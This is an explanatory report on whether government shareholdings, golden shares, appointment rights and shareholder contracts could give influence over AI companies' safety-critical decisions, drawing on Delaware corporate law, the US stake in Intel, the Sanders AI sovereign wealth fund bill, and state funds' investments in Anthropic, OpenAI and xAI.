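# Government stakes and special rights in AI companies as levers over safety decisions

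## How control of an AI company is divided

Governments mostly influence companies through laws, licences and purchasing, but they can also hold shares or special rights in them. A government may buy ordinary shares. It may hold a golden share, a single share, usually with little or no economic value, that lets its holder veto certain listed decisions. Or it may have an appointment right, which lets it choose one or more directors without winning a shareholder vote. Britain used golden shares when it privatised state companies, and the United States took large stakes in banks and carmakers during the 2008 financial crisis. AI companies are a newer case, and their most serious decisions concern what a powerful model can do and who can access it. Whether shares or special rights give a government any influence over those decisions depends on how the company divides control among its owners,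 directors and executives.

The question became practical in 2025, when the US government started buying stakes in companies without a financial crisis. *America, Incorporated*, an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, describes purchases of about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and 15 percent of the rare-earth miner MP Materials. It recommends creating a sovereign wealth fund (a government-owned investment fund) to manage such holdings, and lists AI first among the fields to invest in. The government also took a golden share in US Steel that year, and proposals for stakes in the AI companies themselves followed.

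### Shareholders, directors and officers

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company, or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. Every other US state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. Owning shares therefore doesn't in itself give an investor the right to run the business. The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, according to *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware. It needs shareholders' consent only for some major transactions, such as a merger.

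Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win the seats, so a shareholder with 10 percent can lose every seat to a united majority. A charter may instead provide for cumulative voting, in which each shareholder has as many votes as it has shares, multiplied by the number of open seats, and may give them all to one candidate. Suppose a shareholder holds a fraction *s* of the stock and *n* seats are open. Counting all the stock as 1, it can give one candidate *sn* votes. To keep that candidate off the board, the other shareholders must elect *n* rivals, and their (1 − *s*)*n* votes come to 1 − *s* for each if split evenly. The candidate is therefore sure to win if *sn* > 1 − *s*, which means *s* > 1/(*n* + 1). With ten seats open, the threshold is a little over 9 percent,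 so a 10 percent stake guarantees one seat.

A single board seat gives a government little power on its own. A board acts by a majority of the directors present, so if all ten members of a board attend, one director needs the support of five others. Palladino, in *Public Equity Stakes in U.S. Economic Policymaking*, accepts that a government's director will usually be in this position and will have to persuade the others. Delaware, however, allows a company's charter to give a particular director more than one vote, which can reduce the support that director needs.

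A board seat also gives far better access to information than a shareholding does. A shareholder who wants to inspect the company's records must show a proper purpose, and will mostly get formal documents such as minutes, annual accounts and papers that went to the board or its committees. For example, a shareholder could ask for a test report that found a model could help somebody build a weapon if an executive had put the report before the board. If the report had stayed with the research team, the shareholder would have to show a compelling need for it and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it was essential to their purpose. A director may examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and a company that wants to refuse must prove that the purpose is improper.

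Directors owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, whoever appointed them. A government's appointee would owe the same duties, unless federal law redirected them towards the public interest, as Palladino proposes. In practice, these duties leave directors a lot of discretion, because under the business judgment rule courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, as long as most of them had no conflicting interest in it. The rule protects a board whether it holds back a profitable model or releases a model too early, provided the release breaks no law.

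The officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior executives, rank below the board and make most of the decisions in any company. A government with an ordinary minority stake therefore has only indirect influence over engineers' work, because it votes for directors, who choose the officers, who instruct staff.

### Charters and shareholder contracts

These rules are only defaults. Under section 151 of the Delaware Code, a charter may create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting power and with special rights, so a shareholder's share of the votes can differ from their share of the equity. In early 2024, the founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company owned about 6.5 percent of the equity and had 40.4 percent of the votes. At the grocery company Giant Food, two families with equal voting stock used another class of stock, which carried votes but no dividends, to break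 deadlocks on the board. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Lehrman v. Cohen* in 1966.

A golden share is a class of stock with only one share. The board can sometimes create one without asking the shareholders, if the charter gives it "blank check" authority to issue preferred stock on terms it chooses, though Palladino cautions that Delaware courts have wanted the charter to mention voting rights expressly. The share is hard to remove once it exists. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a charter amendment needs a board resolution and then a majority of the outstanding voting stock, and any class whose special rights would be harmed votes separately. A government that owned the only share of its class would therefore have to agree to lose its veto. A merger could still remove the veto, since Delaware courts have let companies use mergers to convert preferred stock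 and extinguish its rights, so a careful drafter would give the golden share a vote on mergers too.

Control can also be divided by contract. Shareholders may sign a voting agreement that binds them to vote in a stated way. A contract with the company itself can do more, because it can include consent rights, which let the holder block listed actions by withholding approval. For a time it was unclear how far Delaware law allowed such contracts. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024), a judge on the state's Court of Chancery, struck down an agreement that required the bank's board to get its founder's written approval for eighteen kinds of action. He reasoned that a board that needs permission for virtually everything is not really managing the company. He also observed that the founder could have had most of the same rights through the charter,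 even through "a single golden share".

The Delaware General Assembly changed the rule within five months. Its *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, in force since August 2024, lets a company promise its shareholders that it will take certain actions, avoid them, or seek consent first, so long as the promise does not conflict with the charter and the charter could lawfully have contained it. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court also reversed Laster's decision, but only because the plaintiff had waited too long, suing nine years after the bank disclosed the agreement. The court did not rule on the merits (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). That matters less now that the statute allows a Delaware company to give a government shareholder a veto by signing a contract.

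The veto in the Moelis agreement covered eighteen items, including debt, dividends, new shares, mergers, senior appointments, lawsuits and the annual budget. None concerned product launches. A government that copied its consent rights from ordinary investor practice could block a takeover of an AI company but would have no say over the release of a dangerous model, except perhaps indirectly, through the budget.

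### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that name a public benefit in their charters. Under the Delaware Code, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. This makes it easier for a board to defend a cautious decision that costs shareholders money, but does little to compel one. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it, and they owe no duty to members of the public who would have benefited from a more cautious decision.

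Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, a 2 percent stake is worth $10 billion. A government would meet this threshold with a substantial ordinary stake, but not with only a golden share.

According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's own rules are stricter than the statute. They require the company's directors, when deciding on safety and security, to consider only its mission that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

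### Who takes the safety-critical decisions

Six kinds of decision count here as safety-critical. Company law does not fix who takes them, and practice differs between companies, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

- Starting or continuing a training run. Executives commit the money and the computing power; researchers and engineers launch the run and watch it.
- Using a model internally, before any customer has it. Research and engineering managers can often settle this among themselves.
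- Releasing a model. Executives decide, usually on advice from safety staff, and a board committee may look over their shoulder.
- Restricting a model after an incident. Operational teams act first because they are the ones watching, and executives take over if the restriction is costly.
- Securing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Security staff do the work, within a budget that executives set.
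- Pausing development or deployment. This falls to the chief executive or, if the pause is long or expensive enough, to the board.

OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides on safeguards for the risks the company considers most serious. An internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. The framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes, also needs them during development, so the same decision process also applies during training. Platform safety teams handle incidents more routinely, monitoring models in use and taking enforcement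 action themselves (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI (2026), the framework was still the foundation of the company's approach in May 2026.

How much power the board committee has is less clear. "Oversight" could mean only reading reports after the fact. Not For Private Gain describes an effective approval right that extends to halting a release, but qualifies it with the word "supposedly". The difference would matter a great deal to a government with a director on the board, because Delaware lets a board hand almost all its powers to a committee, and a director who is not on the committee may never vote on a release. At OpenAI the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, so a government would need a seat on the foundation's board rather than the company's. The Moelis agreement guarded against exclusion from committees by entitling the founder's nominees to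 a proportionate number of places on each.

Shareholders ordinarily have no say in the six decisions. Delaware requires a shareholder vote only on structural matters, and none of the six is among them. A minority shareholder who objects cannot call a meeting unless the charter or bylaws (the company's internal rules) give it that power, which the board also holds. A meeting also needs at least ten days' notice, which is a long time during an incident. A shareholder does have a say if it has obtained a consent right that names one of the six decisions, so the wording of special rights matters more than the size of a stake.

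### Sorting government rights

Three distinctions help in comparing the rights a government might hold. The first is between the power to block decisions and the power to initiate them. A veto over releases can keep a model off the market, but it cannot make a company tighten the security of its weights, because someone has to order that work. Even so, if a holder can veto enough decisions, the board has to clear its plans with that holder in advance. Laster thought that eighteen vetoes would have given Moelis's founder control just as surely as eighteen rights of prior approval.

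Rights may also be permanent or contingent. A contingent right takes effect only after a defined event, the trigger. For example, holders of one class of preferred stock in the insurer AIG could elect a "watchdog" director if the company fell behind on dividends. For an AI company, the trigger might be a serious incident or a model that crosses a capability threshold. Either would be harder to establish than a missed payment.

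Finally, a right may or may not come with a financial interest. An ordinary shareholder gains when the company earns more and loses money when a release is delayed. A golden share or an appointment right need not carry a financial interest. At Anthropic, for example, a trust with no financial interest in the company elects some of the directors.

| Right | Block or initiate | Permanent or contingent | Financial interest |
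|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary share (minority stake) | Neither alone; adds votes to one side or the other | Permanent while the holder keeps it | Yes |
| Golden share | Block | Either, as its terms provide | Little or none |
| Appointment right | Initiate the choice of a director, who then has one vote among several | Either | With or without |

Real instruments mix these features. The law professor Saule Omarova, whose work Palladino summarises, has proposed that every large American financial institution issue one golden share to the federal government. The share would have no economic value, but it would give the government a permanent board seat, a veto over listed decisions, and management rights that apply only under set conditions, as an "emergency brake" on activities that threaten the financial system.

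## Minority shares held by the US government and the proposals for AI companies

The US government's stake in Intel is an ordinary minority holding with no special right to block the company's decisions, and the government has promised most of its votes to Intel's board. Intel makes chips rather than AI models, but its deal is relevant because a shareholder's lawsuit has revealed in unusual detail how it was made, and because it served as a template for others. The Los Angeles Times column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* reports that the Trump administration has taken stakes in dozens of public companies.

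### How the government got its Intel shares

The government paid for the shares with grants that it had already awarded to Intel. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided more than $52 billion to encourage semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, and Intel won more of it than any other company. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, describes two awards from late 2024. One, worth up to $7.8 billion, was for plants in four states, and the Commerce Department paid it out as Intel reached milestones. The other, worth up to $3 billion, was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. Paisner is an Intel shareholder who is suing the company's directors, so his account is one-sided, but he takes his figures from Intel's public reports. By late June 2025 the company had received $2.2 billion and had claimed another $850 million that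 it had earned but not yet received.

In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that the CHIPS Act was a "horrible, horrible thing", and his administration withheld the remaining money, saying it was renegotiating terms, according to Attack of the Fanboy's account of a WIRED investigation. After a senator questioned the Chinese investments of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, Trump publicly demanded on August 7 that Tan resign. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump has since said that he told Tan the United States should be given 10 percent of Intel, and that Tan replied he would consider it. Tan did not mention shares when he reported to his board on August 14, so it is unclear whether he and Trump discussed them.

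The first documented offer came by telephone on August 18. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer that the department would release the grants in return for about a tenth of the company. A written term sheet followed two days later. Intel's board approved the deal on August 22, and it closed on August 27.

### What each side received

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice that a listed US company files after a major event, records that the government agreed to pay $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, or $20.47 each. Of that money, $5.7 billion was plant grants brought forward and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave. Trump put the shares' market value at about $11 billion, so the government got a discount of nearly a fifth even if the grants count as a real payment.

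Intel issued 274.6 million of the shares at closing and put the other 158.7 million into escrow until the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If some of those payments never arrive, for whatever reason, the government receives half of the shares left in escrow without paying for them, and Intel cancels the other half.

The commonly cited figure of 9.9 percent is the government's shares as a percentage of Intel's stock before the deal. If the total includes the new shares, the government's full holding is about 9 percent.

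The government also received a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but the government can use it only if Intel ceases to own at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which manufactures chips, within five years. Intel's board may still sell the foundry, but this contingent right could make a sale expensive for the other shareholders. At $62.54 a share, the late-2026 price given by the Los Angeles Times, the government could then buy the stock for about $10 billion less than its market value. A similar warrant could penalise an AI company for abolishing its safety committee, for example, if the drafters found a trigger as easy to verify as a 51 percent holding.

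Intel (2025) announced the deal as a government investment in its common stock. Ars Technica's *Intel details everything that could go wrong* quotes the company as saying that the government would have "no Board representation or other governance or information rights". The government can therefore request, at most, the formal records available to any shareholder.

The government also gave up most of its freedom in voting its Intel shares. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board does not recommend. It need not cast a vote that would break the law, and it may vote freely on any action that would breach the deal, end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government, or seriously hinder Intel in meeting its obligations under the deal. The exception for the government relationship is quite broad and would probably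 cover, for example, a shareholder proposal to stop Intel taking defence work. But all these exceptions apply only to the few questions that reach a shareholder vote.

The grant conditions that the government gave up in return may matter more. A second *Form 8-K* (2025), which Intel filed after the closing, lists those that the Commerce Department removed from the plant grants. Intel no longer had to share cash flow above set thresholds with the government, meet workforce requirements beyond those in law, or reach project milestones before it was paid. The department kept some limits on dividends and share buybacks, foreign expansion, work with certain foreign entities, and changes of control.

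Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* argues that taking equity in Intel in place of a guarantee of new factories runs against the spirit of the CHIPS Act. The trade also reduced the government's influence over what Intel does. While the milestones applied, the Commerce Department could refuse to pay until Intel had built something, and its shares give it no comparable power. A government would make a similar trade with an AI company if it dropped the security conditions in a contract in exchange for stock.

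### What the voting pledge is worth to the board

The main beneficiaries of the pledge are Intel's directors. Suppose the government holds a fraction *g* of the stock, and a fraction *t* of all the other shares vote. The total number of votes is *g* + (1 − *g*)*t*. Opponents of the board need more than half of that total, and they have to find all of it among the other shareholders. As a fraction of the votes that those shareholders cast, they need more than

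1/2 + *g* / (2(1 − *g*)*t*).

With a 9.9 percent stake and 75 percent of the other shares voting, this comes to about 57 percent instead of 50. The threshold rises as turnout falls, from a little over 55 percent if every share votes to 61 percent at 50 percent turnout. Using 9 percent for the stake lowers these numbers only slightly.

Mergers work differently, because Delaware requires the approval of a majority of all outstanding shares, not just of those voted. The board starts with 9.9 percent of all shares and needs more than 50 percent, so it can win with the support of about 44.5 percent of the other shares.

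Paisner treats the pledge as a private benefit to the directors. He argues that they could have issued non-voting stock to the government but instead "grabbed the voting power" for themselves. Intel concedes part of the point in its filing, where it warns investors that the arrangement will reduce other stockholders' influence over the choice of directors.

A government stake in an AI company on Intel's terms would make it harder for investors to remove directors, whether they had released dangerous models or held back a profitable one out of caution. The government could not choose which directors to protect unless one of the exceptions applied.

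### Pressure on the board, and Intel's reply

Documents unsealed in Paisner's suit in November 2026 describe the August 18 call. According to internal notes quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*, Shapiro warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that the president expected to announce a deal that Friday. He said that the board could refuse, but that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also asked the board to consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers. According to the minutes of a later board meeting, the directors found the proposed economic terms unattractive.

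Paisner calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers dispute that and say the company negotiated a mutually beneficial agreement, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. In their motion to dismiss the suit, they say that there was some negotiation, and that the deal made the remaining grants available immediately and aligned stockholders' interests with the government's.

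There is a little evidence that Intel negotiated the terms. A Los Angeles Times column says the original term sheet included warrants for 9.9 percent of Intel's stock, and the signed agreement has about 4.9 percent. If the column is right, Intel got the warrants halved in two days. But Intel accepted the central demand, a tenth of the company in return for money already awarded, as Shapiro had stated it.

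The evidence is mixed on whether Intel received anything of value. Paisner says the government merely promised money it already owed, and Trump boasted that he "PAID ZERO". But by late June Intel had earned and claimed only $850 million of the outstanding sum. Much of the rest still depended on milestones, and according to Lawfare, Intel, which had repeatedly delayed its Ohio plant, plausibly could not have met all its commitments. Early payment without milestones was worth something to a company that had lost $19 billion in 2024. However, Intel certified at closing that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, which suggests it had a fair claim to a good part of the money.

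The government owned no Intel stock when Trump called for Tan's resignation. Its pressure came from its control of the grants and from a president willing to attack an executive in public. Intel has since shown signs of deferring to Washington. Newsquawk's *Intel (INTC) CEO sought US blessing for Intel's secondary offering* relays a Semafor report that Tan sought the administration's blessing before a sale of new shares, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved of the idea. The published terms did not require Tan to ask. He may have done so because the government was a large shareholder or because he remembered the pressure of August 2025, and the report does not show which. The government bought no stock in the sale. Boardroom Alpha (2026) records an offering of up to 242 million shares that August, which would have diluted the government's percentage further.

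Paisner filed his suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery in March 2026. The Commerce Department moved it to federal court the next month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) gives a hearing date of December 10, 2026.

### Whether the government may demand shares at all

Paisner wants the court to cancel the shares. He argues mainly that no law authorises the government to acquire stock in Intel, and that the contract is therefore void whatever Intel received for it. Intel warned investors that a branch of government could later find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable". Because the stake could be voided, it is a weak basis for long-term oversight.

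The government's best argument that the Intel deal is legal, which Lawfare sets out and does not find implausible, relies on broad statutory wording. The CHIPS Act tells the Commerce Department to give chipmakers financial assistance, and neither permits nor forbids taking equity in return. The law that funded it lets the department enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. If "financial assistance" can include an equity investment, this wording covers the Intel deal. The department relies on the same language in court. In 2022 the Senate declined to adopt an amendment from Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren that would have required grant recipients to hand over warrants or equity. That counts somewhat against the government, although declining to require such transfers did not prohibit them.

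Two more general rules could prevent the government from acquiring shares. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency needs specific legal authority to acquire a corporation "to act as an agency". A 9.9 percent holding without control probably does not fall under this rule, but a controlling one might. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects Congress to give clear authorization before an agency takes on decisions of vast economic and political significance. An occasional minority stake might be allowed, but a policy of collecting shares from a whole industry would be more vulnerable to challenge.

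The closest precedent is *Starr International Company v. United States*. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the insurer AIG $85 billion, and the government took nearly 80 percent of the company as a condition of the loan. Starr, a large AIG shareholder, sued. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims held that the Federal Reserve Act authorised the loan but not the demand for equity, which was therefore an illegal exaction even though AIG's board had voted to accept the terms. The court awarded Starr nothing because it found that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless.

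In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the ruling, holding that the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. The court did not decide whether the government had been entitled to the stock, so the case leaves the question of legality open. Under the court's reasoning, the right to challenge such a deal belongs to the company, which has usually just agreed to it and has reasons not to offend the government.

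Paisner drafted his suit to avoid this problem by suing on Intel's behalf, so any recovery would go to Intel. But a shareholder who sues for a company must normally first ask its board to sue, or show that asking would be futile. Paisner argues that asking would be futile because the directors approved the deal, feared Trump's attacks, and gained votes from the pledge. If he fails on that point, the court may never rule on the question of authority.

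The government has a weaker legal position with AI companies. If a company has no CHIPS Act award, the government cannot offer it its own grant money in exchange for stock. Title III of the Defense Production Act, the likely basis of the stake in MP Materials, lets the president make purchases to build up productive capacity without regard to many other laws, but only with money that Congress has appropriated. The Development Finance Corporation, a government lender that promotes development around the world, has express power to buy minority stakes and, according to Lawfare, could arguably accept shares that a company had agreed to give another agency. An administration could perhaps combine these powers to acquire a small stake if the company consented. It would almost certainly need Congress to authorise a large stake, or one that the company did not want to give. Congress authorised the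 stakes in banks and carmakers in 2008 and 2009, and the warrants that the government took in airlines during the coronavirus pandemic.

### From a wealth fund to half of every company

AI companies have proposed public stakes as a way to share the financial gains from AI. An April 2026 OpenAI paper proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in the growth AI produces. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly proposed that the government hold 5 percent of the company, a stake worth $42.6 billion at its early 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic reportedly took no part in the talks.

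A 5 percent stake would be valuable but would give the government very little power. Even under cumulative voting, it would guarantee the government a board seat only if at least twenty seats were being filled at once. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation appoints the directors, so ordinary shareholders do not choose the board.

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a plan to give the public half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with voting rights and seats on their boards (Fortune (2026)). He introduced it as a bill, S. 4825, on June 18. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* presents OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporting such a fund to ensure that AI "is developed safely". But its quotations from OpenAI and Musk concern income, and only the one from Anthropic, about a fund that would "shape the sector's behavior", mentions influence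 over the companies.

The bill reaches well beyond the three companies in the announcement. It covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from four kinds of business:

- AI data centres
- chips and other computing equipment for those data centres or for large-scale AI
- developing, distributing or selling AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations
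- advanced robotics.

A covered company would have 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else. It could not share an officer or director with an entity outside the AI industry. As written, this rule would bar anyone from sitting on the boards of both OpenAI and its foundation.

The transfer would be a tax paid in stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, leaving the government with half. The same rule would apply to each class of stock, including any that elects directors, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would owe the government the same number. The American Action Forum, which criticises the plan, points out that the bill overrides the board and shareholder approvals normally needed to issue stock. Bernie Sanders's office values the resulting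 fund at $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage and vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. One member would need experience in AI, and another would represent public safety or national security. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own a stake in a covered company, or work for one in the five years after leaving the commission.

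The commission would also choose the fund's representatives on company boards. Under the bill, these directors would not owe the usual loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders, but would pursue five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it. This goes further than the balancing duty in a public benefit corporation. Because the bill does not rank the five goals, a representative could cite it to justify either delaying a model for public safety or releasing it because the company needed the revenue to stay solvent.

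Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. In August 2026, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed the last action as the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Members elected in November take their seats only in the next Congress, so both chambers would have to pass the bill with their current members before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Otherwise the bill lapses, and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

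### What exactly half of the votes can do

According to Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the commission would use its votes both to stop company decisions that harm the public and to promote ones that benefit it. Exactly half of the votes is much better suited to blocking. Under Delaware's default rules, the results would be roughly these:

| Shareholder decision | Votes needed | What the fund could do with exactly half |
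|---|---|---|
| Merger, charter amendment or removal of a director | More than half of all outstanding voting shares | Block it; carry it only with at least one more share |
| Ordinary resolution | A majority of the shares present at the meeting | Block it; carry it if some other shares stay away |
| Election of directors | More votes than the rival candidate | Win if the other shares split or stay away; tie if they all vote together |

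In a company with many small investors, a fund with half the voting shares would usually win. If 75 percent of the other shares voted, the fund would have 57 percent of the votes present. Winning would be harder at the leading AI developers, where a few founders and large investors hold much of the stock and can be expected to vote. If all the other shareholders stayed away, they could also stop any meeting from taking place, because a Delaware meeting normally needs a majority of the voting shares to be present, and exactly half is not a majority. If an election ended in a tie, the existing directors would stay in office until someone replaced them, and a court could be asked to appoint a custodian to break the deadlock.

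However, a single share buyback or a serious tax dispute could turn the government's blocking stake into control. If a company with 100 million shares in private hands bought back one million of them, the fund's 100 million shares would become 50.25 percent of the total. The bill also raises the government's share to 60 percent when a company underpays the tax.

Shareholders do not ordinarily vote on safety-critical decisions, so the commission would have to act through its directors. If it held half the seats on a board of ten and its five directors voted together, they could block a model release that needed board approval, but they could not pass a proposal to pause development, strengthen security or dismiss the chief executive without a sixth vote. Management often does not need the board's approval to release a model. If executives already had that authority, the five directors could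 not revoke it on their own. A deadlocked board leaves decisions with the officers who were already making them, which in a fast-moving company favours release.

With majority control, the commission could order a pause at one company, but it would still have trouble arranging one across the industry. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes at competing companies in any way that coordinates their competitive conduct, or has that effect. The clause exists to stop a common owner from fixing prices or dividing markets, and a common owner would be dangerous without it. But when to release a model is also a competitive decision, so on a plain reading the bill would forbid the government to try to slow all the leading AI companies at once. Owning half of each company would put the government in an unusually good position to do this, so that none of them lost ground by being careful.

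## State investment funds that already own shares in AI companies

While Congress considers a public fund for AI shares, several other governments already own shares in leading AI developers, mostly through state investment funds such as sovereign wealth funds and public investment banks. The known stakes are small, and neither the funds nor the developers have disclosed any special rights attached to the shares.

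### Who owns what

Anthropic's state investors are the best documented because the company names its main backers after each funding round. When it raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation in September 2025, it listed two state funds among the significant investors: GIC, which manages assets for the government of Singapore, and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA). GIC and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion round in February 2026, at a $380 billion valuation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) names MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment vehicle that specialises in AI, as a co-leader. Anthropic also named QIA and Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, as investors in the round.

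GIC, MGX and Temasek invested again in May 2026, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic did not name QIA that time, so QIA may have stayed out or bought too little to be listed. ActuIA's *Anthropic at $965B* points out that no European public fund is among the named investors.

MGX also bought shares in OpenAI in 2024, and MGX and QIA both invested in xAI that year. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state, put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so these investors now hold SpaceX shares.

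Other governments have invested at home. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, has owned part of Mistral, the country's leading model developer, since 2023. Britain has a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support domestic companies, but the country's best-known developer, Google DeepMind, belongs entirely to Alphabet. In India, the government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI in return for public support, according to reports cited by Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*

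| State investor | Developer | Home or foreign | When it invested | Amount | Special rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Foreign | September 2025, February and May 2026 | More than $4.5 billion in total, reportedly | Undisclosed |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | Foreign | February and May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Foreign | February and May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
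| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | Foreign | September 2025, February 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | Foreign | 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| MGX and QIA | xAI, now in SpaceX | Foreign | 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now in SpaceX | Foreign | Early 2026 | $3 billion | Undisclosed |
| Bpifrance (France) | Mistral | Home | From 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
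| Indian government | Sarvam AI | Home | Possible stake, reported by July 2026 | "Small" | None agreed publicly |

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, citing Bloomberg, puts GIC's investment in Anthropic at $4.5 billion. That sum would have bought about 2.5 percent of the company at the September 2025 valuation, or about 0.5 percent at the May 2026 valuation. GIC's actual stake was probably between the two, and new shares have since diluted it. Anthropic's IPO prospectus identified only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders and generally did not name investors with less than 5 percent, so the state funds presumably all hold less than that.

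A stake of that size carries almost no voting power at Anthropic. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A fund with 2 percent of the ordinary voting shares would therefore have about 1 percent of the vote on those matters. It would also have no say over most of the board, because Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the directors.

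The funds may have had contractual rights that nobody has published. Investors in private companies often negotiate access to financial information, for example, although these rights usually end when the company goes public.

### How a fund without votes can have influence

A company that expects to need a fund's money again has a reason to keep the fund happy. Anthropic sold shares in three large rounds within nine months, so its executives always had the next round to think about. The fund doesn't have to demand anything, because executives can guess what would annoy it and avoid it.

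The strength of this influence depends on how much replacing the fund would cost the company, which may be far less than the fund invests. A company that raises *R* at a valuation of *V*, including the new money, sells a fraction *R*/*V* of itself. If a prominent fund drops out, other investors take that as a bad sign, and the valuation falls by a fraction *d*, the company must sell *R*/((1 − *d*)*V*) of itself to raise the same amount.

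In the February 2026 round, *R* was $30 billion and *V* was $380 billion, so Anthropic sold 7.9 percent of itself. A valuation 5 percent lower would have raised that to 8.3 percent, and the extra stake of about 0.4 percent was worth roughly $1.6 billion. A board that believed a model was dangerous could accept that cost. But if no other investor would replace the money, the company might have to cancel a training run or a data centre, and the fund could ask for much more.

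Anthropic was preparing to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the need for capital in a Slack message to staff, which WIRED obtained in July 2025. He estimated the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more" and said that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

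Anthropic's openness to Gulf investment was a change of policy. The company had declined Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, according to *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025), and Amodei had argued in a 2024 essay that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. A UAE firm did buy Anthropic shares, but from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, which had owned about 8 percent of the company.

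The memo's main safeguard was to keep any Gulf investment "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that investors gained no leverage. According to The American Bazaar, Amodei planned to take the money that came without conditions and refuse if investors later asked for more. But he wrote that "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could still give them "some soft power", and he worried that the largest sums might be hard to get without concessions.

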